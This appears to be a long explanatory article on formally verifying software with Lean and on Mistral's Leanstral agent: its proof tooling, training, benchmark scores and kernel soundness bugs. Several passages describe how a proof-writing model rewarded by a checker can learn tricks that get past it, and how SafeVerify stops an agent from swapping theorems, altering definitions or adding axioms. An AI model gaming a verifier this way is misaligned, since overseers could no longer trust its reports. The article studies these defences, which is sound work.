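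- Aeneas handles only safe Rust. Programmers can mark blocks of code as "unsafe" to do things that the compiler cannot check, and Lean's developers attribute about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software to such code.
- Aeneas cannot directly translate certain generic functions, which work on any type of number that meets some conditions.
- Charon cannot see inside outside libraries, so Aeneas cannot translate calls to them.

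When Aeneas could not translate a function, the researchers sometimes rewrote it. For example, the function fold_matrix in the cryptographic toolkit Plonky3 works with many kinds of number, and they wrote a simpler version, fold_step, that uses only 64-bit numbers. They proved that none of fold_step's 13 arithmetic operations overflows, given limits on the inputs, and that its result matches the mathematical definition.

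That is a strong result about fold_step. Klaus and colleagues describe fold_step as equivalent to the production code, but the kernel cannot confirm this because fold_matrix was never translated into Lean. If Plonky3's programmers later introduced a bug into fold_matrix, the proof about fold_step would still pass.

The translation can also be wrong. Klaus and colleagues used Hax, another tool that translates Rust into Lean, but they cite an independent analysis that found some of its translations differed in meaning from the original Rust, so they used it only for simple functions.

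Writing the program in Lean avoids the translation, but a compiler still has to turn the program into code a machine can run. The course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explain that the compiler first removes the proofs, because the running program does not need them. Lean programmers can also use the keywords `implemented_by` and `extern` to run different code, usually faster, in place of the function in the theorem. If the replacement code has a bug, the program can give wrong answers despite a valid proof.

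### Gaps and added assumptions

People who write long proofs often leave parts for later. In Lean, they can write `sorry` in place of any proof. Lean gives a warning but treats the theorem as proved, so work on the rest can continue. Internally, `sorry` is an axiom that supplies a proof of any statement.

Unfinished proofs can stay in published code for months. Klaus and colleagues stated six theorems about another Plonky3 function, which decides how quickly a cryptographic check shrinks its data. Aleph, an AI prover from the company Logical Intelligence, proved two of them in February 2026. The other four were still marked `sorry` in May, although a summary table in the same paper lists six theorems for this function under "What was proved". The table may count separate proofs through Aeneas, but a reader would have to examine the code to find out.

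An added axiom can undermine a proof in the same way, but less visibly. Most Lean proofs use no axioms beyond three standard ones, which mathematicians accept. Anyone can declare another, and if it contradicts the rest, every statement becomes provable. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that `sorry` uses.

*SafeVerify* is a tool that automates this inspection. The user supplies a target file with the statements to prove, in which `sorry` takes the place of each missing proof, and the agent supplies a finished file. SafeVerify then does the following:

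1. It passes the contents of both files through the kernel again, in case the agent's code tampered with Lean's record of what it had checked.
2. It confirms that every theorem in the target appears in the finished file with the same name and the same statement, so the agent cannot replace a hard theorem with an easy one.
3. It confirms that complete definitions are unchanged, so the agent cannot change what the words in the statement mean.
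4. It rejects any proof that depends on an axiom other than the three standard ones. This catches `sorry`.

Unless the user modifies it, SafeVerify does not recheck the libraries that a file imports. It also does not check for `implemented_by` or `extern`, so it cannot confirm that the verified function is the one that will run.

Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones and recommends a stricter checking tool, comparator, for both. This makes sense given how developers train proof-writing models. If training rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its work, it also rewards any trick that gets past the checker.

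### Errors in the kernel

In March, Mistral called Lean "a perfect verifier". On 25 July 2026 the programmer Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Mathematicians have believed this for decades. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry` and the kernel accepted it, but it was invalid because it relied on a bug in the kernel.

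de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the cause. Lean lets users define a data type by listing the ways to build its values, and such definitions can contain one another. To process a nested definition, the kernel generates a simpler helper type. If the definition had a parameter that none of its contents mentioned, the parameter disappeared from the helper type and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction, and any statement at all follows from a contradiction.

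On 28 July another programmer, Kiran Gopinathan, reduced the false proof to a short example and reported the bug. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour and released it that day. The flaw was in Lean's code, not its logical rules. Ordinary proofs could not trigger it by accident, because it required a program that bypassed Lean's usual checks and sent a malformed definition straight to the kernel.

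Lean users can also check proofs with independent kernels written by other programmers. Kumar's proof still passed nanoda, the best known of these. Nanoda did not have Lean's bug, but Kumar used a week-old version with a different one, and his proof exploited both. According to Lean's release note (2026), a proof exploiting Lean's bug could also get past comparator.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He also argued that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle builds complicated data types from a few basic principles outside its kernel, so a mistake in that work cannot produce a contradiction.

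Paulson's point about size fits this case, because the bug was in the kind of feature that Isabelle keeps out of its kernel. His point about independent checkers became weaker two days after his post, when de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI to find several more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. An attacker now needs errors in several programs at once, which is much harder than finding one, though Kumar's proof shows that it is possible.

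Lean's September notes on version 4.34.0 (2026) list repairs for three more soundness problems that AI testing had uncovered. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a single command to run them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

One of these, con-leche, has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Another, con-ron, is a Rust translation of con-leche that the team verified with Aeneas. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to share exactly the same bug, so checking a proof with both kernels protects against compiler errors.

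This argument is partly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. That proof also assumes that a form of set theory is free of contradictions. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, and this one is modest by mathematical standards. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers can be proved in Lean exactly when it can be proved in standard set theory with one well-studied extension. Nearly all statements about what a program computes are of this kind.

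### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard published his post in November 2026, a month after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many with Lean code. He proposed four questions to answer before believing that Lean has confirmed a result, especially if an AI wrote the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reproduces all four and applies them to 26 Lean files behind claims on its own AI-written website.

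1. **"Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?"** Someone has to read the Lean statement and its definitions, and compare them with the claim in the paper. Artificial Wasteland corrected 13 sentences on its site that claimed more than the Lean files proved.
2. **"Does the code compile?"** Lean must process the whole file without errors. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, his computer ran out of memory. He would not comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. At Artificial Wasteland, 2 of the 26 files no longer compiled in the latest version of Lean.
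3. **"Does the code prove the theorem as stated?"** A file can compile with a `sorry` or an extra axiom in it, or with a changed definition in a library it imports. Artificial Wasteland found none of these. But eight theorems now depended on a standard axiom that the site had promised not to use, because a new version of Lean had changed how it filled in one step.
4. **"Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?"** Independent kernels are the main protection. Lean's full set of kernel checks accepted all 26 files after the site had repaired them.

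The files at Artificial Wasteland did well on all the checks a computer can do and worst on the one that requires reading. Buzzard found the same weakness in OpenAI's release. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

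OpenAI had never claimed the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were complete. He had no reason to think the results would fail his other tests, though in many cases nobody had yet run them. But a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" would have been misled in about 13% of cases.

Buzzard's questions cover three of the four premises about verified code. They don't cover the fourth, that the Lean text matches the program that runs, because a mathematical theorem has no program to run. Someone who relies on an agent's verified software needs to ask a fifth question about how the code got from Lean to the machine, or from the machine's language into Lean.

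### The guarantee

If the kernel is sound and the proof uses only the standard axioms, the theorem is true in every case that its assumptions cover. For a program, that includes rare inputs and combinations of inputs that no tester would think of. The guarantee is just as strong when an unreliable model wrote the proof, and it holds as long as the program and the definitions stay the same.

A checked proof also reduces what people have to read, because they can skip the proof and read the statement, its definitions and the list of axioms. For the classification of finite simple groups, that is about 5,600 lines, while the file with the statement imports more than 250,000. For plus2 there is no reduction, because the statement is longer than the program.

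Verified code is therefore most useful where a short specification covers a complicated program. For example, a fast encryption routine has to give the same results as a simple textbook version, and decompressing a compressed file has to return the original. Most business software has no such short specification, so someone would first have to decide exactly what it should do in every case. In the project by Klaus and colleagues, AI provers handled routine proofs well, but engineers still designed the specifications and chose the mathematical definitions. If agents take over the proofs, as Mistral hopes, more of a programmer's work will be writing and checking specifications.

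## How Leanstral works

Mistral uses the name Leanstral for a set of weights, an agent and an online service. The weights are a mixture of experts with the same dimensions as Small 4. The agent is those weights used within Vibe, which runs on the user's computer. The service is an API that gives Vibe or any other program access to a copy of the weights on Mistral's servers.

In the standard setup, a user types `vibe --agent lean` in a Lean project, and Vibe sends each request to Mistral's API. A company can instead run the weights on its own server and connect Vibe to that server. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, the model card for the current version, gives an example with four graphics chips and a settings file of about twenty lines. The file selects a system prompt for Lean work, turns reasoning on and gives each command up to 20 minutes to finish. A company with confidential code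 has a reason to run the model itself, because Mistral said in March that it was offering the API partly to collect "observability data" for future models.

The software that runs Leanstral's weights greatly affects its results. In *AIProver*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested Leanstral 1.5 on translating 771 theorems and their proofs from prose into Lean, with four attempts at each. It produced a complete and faithful translation for 3.0% of them without tools and 12.6% with tools. It reached 22.6% when run inside a program that another AI had repeatedly rewritten to suit the task. The weights were the same each time, so a score for "Leanstral" is hard to interpret without knowing what software ran it.

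### The promise and the release

In March, Mistral called Leanstral "the first major step" towards agents that prove their own programs correct. Mistral trained the released model for the narrower job of working in existing Lean projects, and tested it on completing proofs and adding definitions in the project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. In such work, people have usually decided what to prove before the agent starts.

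The July post on version 1.5 still described the model as "primarily trained for mathematics", although it also reported work on code. In the examples that Mistral published with the two versions, Leanstral translated definitions from Rocq, repaired a script, and proved or disproved properties of existing code. Users can also ask it to write a substantial new program and prove it correct, but none of the examples include this, and Mistral has not shown how well it works.

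### One run, step by step

Suppose a file contains this unfinished theorem, and the user asks the agent to complete it:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  sorry
```

A run could go like this:

1. **Read the file.** Vibe sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a command to open the file. Vibe runs the command and adds the file's text to the context.
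2. **Look at the goal.** The model asks the Lean language server, the program that supplies code editors with live error messages, what remains to be proved at `sorry`. The answer is `n : Nat ⊢ 0 + n = n`. Everything before the ⊢ is known, and the statement after it is the goal.
3. **Edit.** The model replaces `sorry` with `rfl`, a tactic that proves an equation if both sides become identical once Lean has applied the definitions.
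4. **Compile and read the error.** Lean reports that `rfl` failed. It defines addition by recursion on the second number, so *n* + 0 reduces to *n* immediately, but 0 + *n* cannot be reduced while *n* is unknown.
5. **Try again.** With the error in its context, the model switches to induction. It proves the statement for 0, then proves that if it holds for *k* it also holds for *k* + 1. The language server now lists a separate goal for each case.
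6. **Stop.** When the file compiles without errors and without `sorry`, the model reports back to the user.

An experienced Lean user would finish this in one step, because Lean's library already contains the theorem. Finding the right theorem is much of the work in a real project. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of a similar agent, describes a tool that looks up the exact type and definition of any name in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. With this tool, the model doesn't have to rely on its memory of a library that changes constantly.

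Mistral says it trained Leanstral specifically to use lean-lsp-mcp, a free add-on that connects agents to the language server. The add-on uses MCP, a common standard for giving models access to tools. Users have to install the add-on separately, which Mistral strongly recommends. Without it, the agent can still run the Lean compiler from the command line and read the errors.

A sample reply in the model card shows what can go wrong when Leanstral has no tools. The model defines a counter that goes up by one at each step, then writes that a single step can take the counter from 0 to any positive number and that the proof is "trivial (by induction)". The statement is false, since one step from 0 reaches only 1, so any attempt to prove it in Lean would have failed.

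### A script that a new Lean version broke

Mistral's best example of this loop in March came from a question on the Proof Assistants Stack Exchange, a public forum. A user's script had stopped compiling in Lean 4.29.0-rc6, a test release too recent for Leanstral's training data. The script contained this line:

```lean
def T2 := List Bool
```

This makes T2 another name for the type "list of true-or-false values". The failure came later, at the tactic `rw` (short for "rewrite"), which takes an equation, looks for one side of it in the goal and replaces it with the other. Here it could no longer find `(L2 n).length`, the length of a particular list.

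Leanstral wrote test code that reproduced the error, traced the problem to the definition of T2, and proposed changing one word:

```lean
abbrev T2 := List Bool
```

When `rw` searches for a match, it automatically replaces a name defined with `abbrev` by its definition, but it generally leaves a name defined with `def` alone. This keeps the search fast and predictable, but two expressions can fail to match because one mentions `T2` and the other `List Bool`. The script had worked before, so the new version was probably stricter about replacing names defined with `def`.

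T2 and `List Bool` are equal by definition whether T2 is declared with `def` or `abbrev`, and the kernel accepts either type in place of the other. The keyword only affects how readily tactics use that equality. Mistral's explanation was slightly inaccurate because it said that `abbrev` makes the new name "immediately definitionally equal" to the original type, which suggests that `def` does not.

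The repair is small, and Mistral chose the example itself, so it is weak evidence of how often Leanstral succeeds. But it shows why access to a compiler matters. Leanstral could not have learned about this version of Lean in training, so it had to run code to determine how that version behaved.

### Why many attempts help

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can fail at a proof on one attempt and succeed on the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 20% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is about 83%.

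Lean's checker automatically identifies any valid proof among the eight attempts, so the user can ignore the rest. For most writing tasks, someone would have to read all eight drafts. The checker has to be very reliable, though. If it wrongly accepted 1% of bad proofs, there would be a 63% chance of it accepting at least one of 100 bad attempts.

Repeated attempts help less than the formula suggests, because attempts by the same model are not independent. The model proves some theorems easily and cannot prove others however often it tries. In March, Leanstral's score on FLTEval rose from 21.9 with one attempt to only 31.9 with sixteen.

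Repeated failures to prove a statement also don't show that it is false, because it may just be hard to prove. In the bug-finding system that Mistral described in July, Leanstral made four attempts to prove each property of a program. If all four failed, it made up to four attempts to prove the opposite, which would show that the property was false.

### Runs longer than the context

Long proofs can produce far more text than the model can take in at once. Leanstral's maximum context is 256,000 tokens, and Mistral recommends staying below 200,000. Mistral's sample settings for Vibe trigger context compaction at 168,000 tokens. The software then replaces the session history with a much shorter summary, and the model continues from that.

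Mistral has not said what its summaries contain. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes the technique in detail for an agent that writes code for AI chips. That agent's model summarises what it has tried, the constraints it has discovered, its design decisions, the errors it has fixed, the current code, the latest test result and the next step. The original instructions stay in the context word for word, and the files on disk do not change.

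Leanstral 1.5 used 2.7 million tokens and 22 compactions in a proof about AVL trees, which store sorted data so that a program can find, add or remove an item quickly. A model limited to a single context would have run out of room less than a tenth of the way through.

Summaries can contain mistakes. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a wrong variable name in a summary later caused an error. In Lean, such mistakes mostly waste effort, because Lean checks the finished proof in the files, not the summary. Leaving out an instruction such as "do not change this definition" would be more serious, because the file might still compile but would prove something else. The user would therefore also need a check like *SafeVerify*, which compares the result with the original statements.

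### How Mistral trained version 1.5

In March Mistral promised a technical report on its training approach, but it does not appear to have published one. In October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) still cited the July blog post as its source on Leanstral 1.5. The post names three training stages: mid-training, which continues the next-token prediction of pre-training on more specialised text, then supervised fine-tuning, and finally reinforcement learning with the CISPO algorithm.

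Mistral AI's model card lists the March version of Leanstral as the base model for Leanstral 1.5. It also places 1.5 in the Small 4 family, so Mistral probably built the March version from Small 4.

#### CISPO

CISPO stands for Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS means importance sampling. The Chinese company MiniMax introduced it in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The difference is the attempt's advantage, *A*. If two of eight attempts succeed, and success earns 1 and failure 0, the average is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.)

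The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the average, over every token in every attempt, of

*w* × *A* × log *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives the token. Tokens in successful attempts become more likely and tokens in failed attempts less likely.

Developers use each batch of attempts for several updates, so after the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the attempts. The factor *w* corrects for this and equals the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The algorithm also clips *w*, keeping it within fixed limits so that no single token can dominate.

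PPO and GRPO, two widely used older algorithms, can stop learning from a token once this ratio passes the limit. Suppose the limit is 1.2, and one update raises the probability of a useful token from 1% to 3%. The ratio is 3, so the older algorithms ignore the token for the rest of the batch. CISPO keeps learning from it with *w* set to 1.2. MiniMax found that the older method was losing rare words such as "wait" and "recheck", which a model uses when it starts to correct itself. That would particularly hurt a model that spends much of its time repairing failed proofs, though Mistral has not explained why it chose CISPO.

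Research on CISPO is mixed. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison in which CISPO achieved the best final performance of the recent algorithms tested. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) found that training can become unstable because CISPO never drops a token. Mistral published no comparison with another algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell how much CISPO contributed to Leanstral's results.

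#### The two training environments

In one environment, the model receives a theorem statement and has to prove or disprove it. It submits a whole proof, then revises it using the compiler's errors and resubmits until a proof compiles or the budget runs out. Disproving statements is useful practice for work on real code, where the property being checked may well be false.

In the other environment, which is much closer to a programmer's job, the model works in a file system, where it edits files, runs commands and consults the language server. The tasks include finishing partial proofs in a project and building the smaller theorems those proofs depend on, and a task can last through several compactions. Mistral's modified copy of SafeVerify then checks the final result against a list of target theorems, so the model gets no reward for proving an easier statement.

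If every attempt in a group fails, they all have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Jana and colleagues, who trained Leanstral 1.5 further, dealt with this by giving partial credit, such as for an incomplete proof of the correct statement. In its post, Mistral mentions only success and failure. If those were the only rewards, Mistral needed problems hard enough to teach the model something but easy enough for it to solve occasionally.

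Training a model on repeated attempts doesn't guarantee that it learns to repair its mistakes. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used a similar setup with Dafny, another language for verified programs. The model mostly improved at first attempts, and its repairs remained unreliable. The AVL proof suggests that Leanstral can keep revising productively for a long time, but Mistral has not published how often it recovers from a failed attempt.

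### Versions

Mistral released the first Leanstral on 16 March 2026 and withdrew it from the API on 30 June, according to Mistral AI's documentation page, *Leanstral* (2026). Mistral dates version 1.5 to 30 June but announced it on 2 July. Vibe switches existing users to version 1.5 automatically. The service is free and still part of Labs, Mistral's experimental range. In late November, Mistral's documentation still listed 1.5 as the replacement for the March model, and there is no sign of a newer version.

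### Was it the first?

Mistral called Leanstral "the first open-source code agent designed for Lean 4" in its March post, but more cautiously called it "our first" in its documentation.

Open-weight models for Lean 4 existed before Leanstral. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 in 2024, a year and a half earlier, and had trained it with feedback from Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2, from 2025, could revise a proof after reading the compiler's errors. But these models wrote proofs for single, self-contained statements, and their developers did not design them to navigate a large project.

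Open agents for Lean also existed. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists several, including Ax-Prover and Numina-Lean-Agent, which came out in January 2026. Numina-Lean-Agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with extra Lean tools. Anyone can download those tools, but the model that writes the proofs is closed.

Mistral's claim is therefore too broad as worded. It may be true in a narrower sense, because Leanstral combined downloadable weights, trained for work in Lean projects, with an agent program whose code is also public. In March, Numina-Lean-Agent users still depended on Anthropic for the model, while Leanstral users could run everything on their own machines.

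## What the tests of Leanstral show

In March, Mistral presented Leanstral mainly as good value, a small model that could compete with closed models at proof work for a fraction of the price. Its evidence was scores on its own test, FLTEval. Version 1.5 scored much higher on the same test in July. Researchers outside Mistral have since found the model a capable prover, but general-purpose agents solved far more problems in the broadest comparison.

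### FLTEval and pass@k

FLTEval consists of pull requests to Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that other project members review before accepting. The model has to complete every proof in the pull request and correctly define any new mathematical concepts. This is closer to everyday work in Lean than solving a competition problem, which is usually a single statement in standard terms. A pull request may contain several connected theorems that may depend on definitions found only in that project.

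Mistral reported its results as pass@k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of *k* attempts. Pass@1 is therefore the success rate of a single run, while pass@16 measures how much the model can solve if the user pays for sixteen runs.

Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different scores with more attempts. Suppose one model always solves the same 30 tasks out of 100, and another has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks. With one attempt per task, both solve 30 on average. With eight attempts, the first model still solves 30 and the second solves almost 60.

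### The March results

Mistral compared Leanstral with three of Anthropic's Claude models, apparently giving each of those one attempt per task. In order of cost, the results were:

| Model | Attempts per task | Cost of the whole test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral | 1 | $18 | 21.9 |
| Leanstral | 2 | $36 | 26.3 |
| Leanstral | 4 | $72 | 29.3 |
| Leanstral | 8 | $145 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | $184 | 23.0 |
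| Leanstral | 16 | $290 | 31.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | $549 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | $1,650 | 39.6 |

Leanstral's results compare best with those of the cheaper Claude models. With two attempts, it scored 2.6 points more than Sonnet at about a fifteenth of the cost. It also beat Haiku at a fifth of the cost.

Mistral reported that Leanstral also outscored three much larger open-weight models. GLM-5 levelled off at about 16.6 and Kimi K2.5 at about 20.1, both below Leanstral's score with a single attempt. Qwen3.5 reached 25.4 with four attempts, against 29.3 for Leanstral. These models have between 397 billion and about a trillion parameters, so Mistral's specialised training seems to have made up for a large difference in size.

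The comparison with Opus is weaker. Mistral wrote that Opus cost 92 times as much to run as Leanstral, which is correct when each model makes one attempt. But with one attempt Leanstral scored 21.9, little more than half of Opus's 39.6. Leanstral needed sixteen attempts to reach its best score, which was still 7.7 points below Opus's, and at that point Opus cost less than six times as much.

More attempts would probably not have closed the gap with Opus. Each doubling of the attempts doubled the cost, but the gains shrank from 4.4 points to 3.0, 1.7 and then 0.9. An extra point cost about $4 in the first doubling and about $160 in the last, nearly as much as the $177 per point that a user would pay to switch from sixteen Leanstral attempts to Opus. If the gains kept halving, Leanstral's score would level off at about 33.

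Leanstral gained less from its third and fourth attempts combined than from its second, although Mistral wrote that it "continues to scale linearly" from two attempts to four. By Mistral's own figures, the second attempt added 4.4 points, and the third and fourth together added 3.0.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Mistral's March post does not give the number of tasks, but if there were 100, the margin of error on a score of 22 would be about eight points either way. That would be too large to tell whether Haiku or Leanstral was better with one attempt.

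Mistral ran Leanstral in Vibe for the benchmark. If it ran the Claude models there too, they may have done worse than they would in Claude Code, which Anthropic builds for them. The $18 figure is probably an estimate based on an ordinary price per token, since Mistral was offering Leanstral free or nearly free at the time, but the post does not give that price.

### Several attempts against one

Comparing sixteen attempts with one is reasonable for finished proofs, because Lean checks which ones are valid. Users care about the total cost and the chance of getting a proof, not the number of attempts.

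Even so, Mistral allowed only its own model repeated attempts in the comparison with Claude. Two Haiku attempts would have cost about $368 and might have scored well above 23.0. Two Opus attempts would have cost $3,300 and probably improved its score as well. A fair comparison would show each model's score at several budgets, but Mistral published those scores only for Leanstral and the open-weight models, not for Claude.

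Repeated attempts also help less with the definitions in FLTEval, because Lean cannot check whether a definition is the one the project needs. Mistral could presumably grade a definition against the version the project had accepted. A user adding a new concept has no accepted version, so someone would have to read the competing definitions and choose one.

The best approach may be to combine the two models. A team could run Leanstral four times on each task, for $72 in total, and give Opus only the tasks that Leanstral fails. If every task cost the same to run on Opus, the Opus bill would fall from $1,650 to about $1,170, and the team would save about a quarter overall. It should solve at least as many tasks as with Opus alone, because Opus would still attempt every task Leanstral failed. The saving would be smaller if those tasks are also the ones that cost the most to run on Opus.

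### Version 1.5 on FLTEval

In July Mistral reported that Leanstral 1.5 scored 28.9 on FLTEval with one attempt and 43.2 with eight. The eight-attempt score was higher than Opus 4.6's 39.6, at one-seventh of the cost. Mistral also published the FLTEval problems, so others could run the test themselves.

Leanstral improved a lot in less than four months. Version 1.5 scored nearly as high in one attempt as the March model did in four. It cost $29 per attempt, based on a total of about $236 (one-seventh of $1,650), up from $18 for the March model, so it probably does more work on each attempt.

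Mistral's July post lists the March model's score with eight attempts (pass@8) as 31.9. In the March table, 31.9 is the score for sixteen attempts, and the score for eight is 31.0. If this is a copying mistake, it slightly understates Leanstral 1.5's gain with eight attempts, which would be 12.2 points rather than 11.3.

The comparison with Opus again gives Leanstral eight attempts and Opus one. With one attempt each, Opus 4.6 was still 10.7 points ahead. Someone who mainly wants a finished proof at a low price has good reason to prefer eight Leanstral attempts, but the result does not show that Leanstral had become the better prover.

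### Competition problems and abstract algebra

Mistral also tested version 1.5 on four sets of self-contained problems. The model solved every problem in miniF2F, which ranges from elementary exercises to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This result barely distinguishes Leanstral from other strong provers, because the best systems already solved more than 99% of the set.

PutnamBench is harder. It contains 672 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Leanstral solved 587 with eight attempts per problem and up to 4 million tokens per attempt. The result depended heavily on that token limit:

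| Maximum tokens per attempt | Problems solved out of 672 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

The last increase let Leanstral solve 94 more problems, over half of the 179 that remained. On FLTEval in March, by contrast, going from eight attempts to sixteen added less than a point. The two results come from different versions and different tests, but they suggest that Leanstral gains more from continuing to work on a proof than from starting again.

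Mistral put the cost at about $4 per problem. At Small 4's output price, $4 would buy about 6.7 million tokens, far fewer than the 32 million that eight full-length attempts could use. If Mistral used a similar price, Leanstral must have finished most problems well before the limit.

The closest competitor in Mistral's comparison was Seed-Prover 1.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, which solved seven fewer problems. Mistral estimated its cost at $300 or more per problem, because its highest setting allows ten days of work on an Nvidia H20 chip. That is about $1.25 per hour. The average cost could be lower because Seed-Prover may not use all ten days, but it would have to be far lower to approach $4.

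Other provers had already done better than Leanstral on PutnamBench, at a higher price. Aleph had solved 668 of the problems by January 2026 at an average of about $68 each, according to Logical Intelligence's product page, *Aleph prover*. By 25 August, Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph had solved all 672 at an average of about $74 each, with the most expensive proof costing $1,469.

Mistral claimed the best results so far on FATE-H and FATE-X, two sets of 100 abstract algebra problems. Leanstral solved 87 of the graduate-level problems in FATE-H but only 34 of the more specialist, PhD-level problems in FATE-X. Abstract algebra depends on long chains of definitions, so both sets test knowledge of Lean's library as well as ingenuity.

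All these scores could be too high if the models saw the solutions in training. *Formal Conjectures*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind and several universities, lists miniF2F, PutnamBench and FATE among the tests with this problem, because their answers appear online. FLTEval may have the same problem, since the finished pull requests are public.

A Lean score also depends on the program that accepts the proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let the `apply?` tactic report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. At least three of the proofs claimed for an earlier model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, relied on this bug, one for a miniF2F problem and two for PutnamBench. Mistral's use of SafeVerify in training makes such proofs less likely in Leanstral's results, but Mistral did not explain in its July post how it checked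 the benchmark proofs.

### A time bound for AVL trees

Mistral published two examples of work on code with version 1.5. The first is the proof about AVL trees, which took 2.7 million tokens.

A binary search tree keeps smaller items to the left of each item and larger ones to the right. To find something, a program starts at the top and goes left or right at each item. This is quick when the tree is wide and shallow. But if items arrive in sorted order, a simple tree becomes one long chain, and a search may have to check every item.

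An AVL tree prevents this. After each insertion or deletion, the program checks whether the two branches below any item differ in height by more than one level, and if they do, it rearranges a few items.

Mistral had Leanstral prove that insertion and deletion in a real implementation take O(log *n*) time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. The code used TimeM, a wrapper that carries a count of steps along with the result of a calculation, which made it possible to state running times in a Lean theorem.

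The proof involved several kinds of work:

1. Leanstral unfolded the TimeM wrapper one layer at a time, because the step counts were mixed in with the program's decisions about where to go next.
2. It used induction on the shape of the tree. It assumed that the time limit held for the branches below an item and proved that it then held for the whole tree, going through every way that the program could rebalance it.
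3. It found that insertion takes at most 48 steps per level of the tree, plus a constant. Mistral described this as almost the lowest limit possible.
4. It proved that the height of the tree grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

The usual argument for the last point starts with the emptiest AVL tree of each height. A tree with *h* levels needs a top item, one branch with *h* − 1 levels and another with at least *h* − 2. If *N*(*h*) is the smallest possible number of items, then

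*N*(*h*) = *N*(*h* − 1) + *N*(*h* − 2) + 1

This gives minimums of 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and so on, growing by about 60% with each level. A tree with 29 levels needs at least 1,346,268 items, so a tree with a million items has at most 28 levels. Leanstral's limit for adding an item to that tree is therefore 1,344 steps plus the constant, whereas a simple tree that had become a chain could take a million steps.

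This is a much more serious result than the proof that plus2 adds two. It concerns a real data structure, and timed runs could not establish it for trees of every size. But the theorem limits the steps that TimeM counts, not the seconds, which also depend on the machine. It is also a single success that Mistral chose to publish. In the July post, Mistral does not mention how many attempts it took or how Leanstral did on similar tasks.

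### The scan of 57 Rust projects

The second example is Mistral's bug-finding system. Aeneas translates Rust code, then Leanstral writes properties for the translated code and tries to prove or disprove them.

Across 57 projects, Mistral reported 47 violated properties. Eleven pointed to genuine bugs, and nobody had previously reported five of those on GitHub.

#### The overflow in varinteger

One bug was in varinteger, a library that stores small whole numbers in fewer bytes than large ones. Negative numbers are awkward for such a library, because computers normally store −1 with the same pattern of bits as the largest positive number of that size. Zigzag encoding avoids this by alternating between positive and negative numbers:

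| Original number | Code |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |

To reverse the process, a program can halve an even code. For an odd code, it can add 1, halve the result and make it negative, so 3 becomes −2.

The largest 64-bit code, 2⁶⁴ − 1, is odd and stands for −2⁶³. The `sign` function in varinteger added 1 to it, giving 2⁶⁴, which does not fit in 64 bits. A debug build crashed at this point, while a release build wrapped the sum round to 0. With the usual formula, the function would then have returned 0 instead of −2⁶³.

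The bug is easy to avoid. On Lib.rs, a catalogue of Rust packages, the documentation for another zigzag library gives a formula that shifts and flips bits instead of adding 1 to the code.

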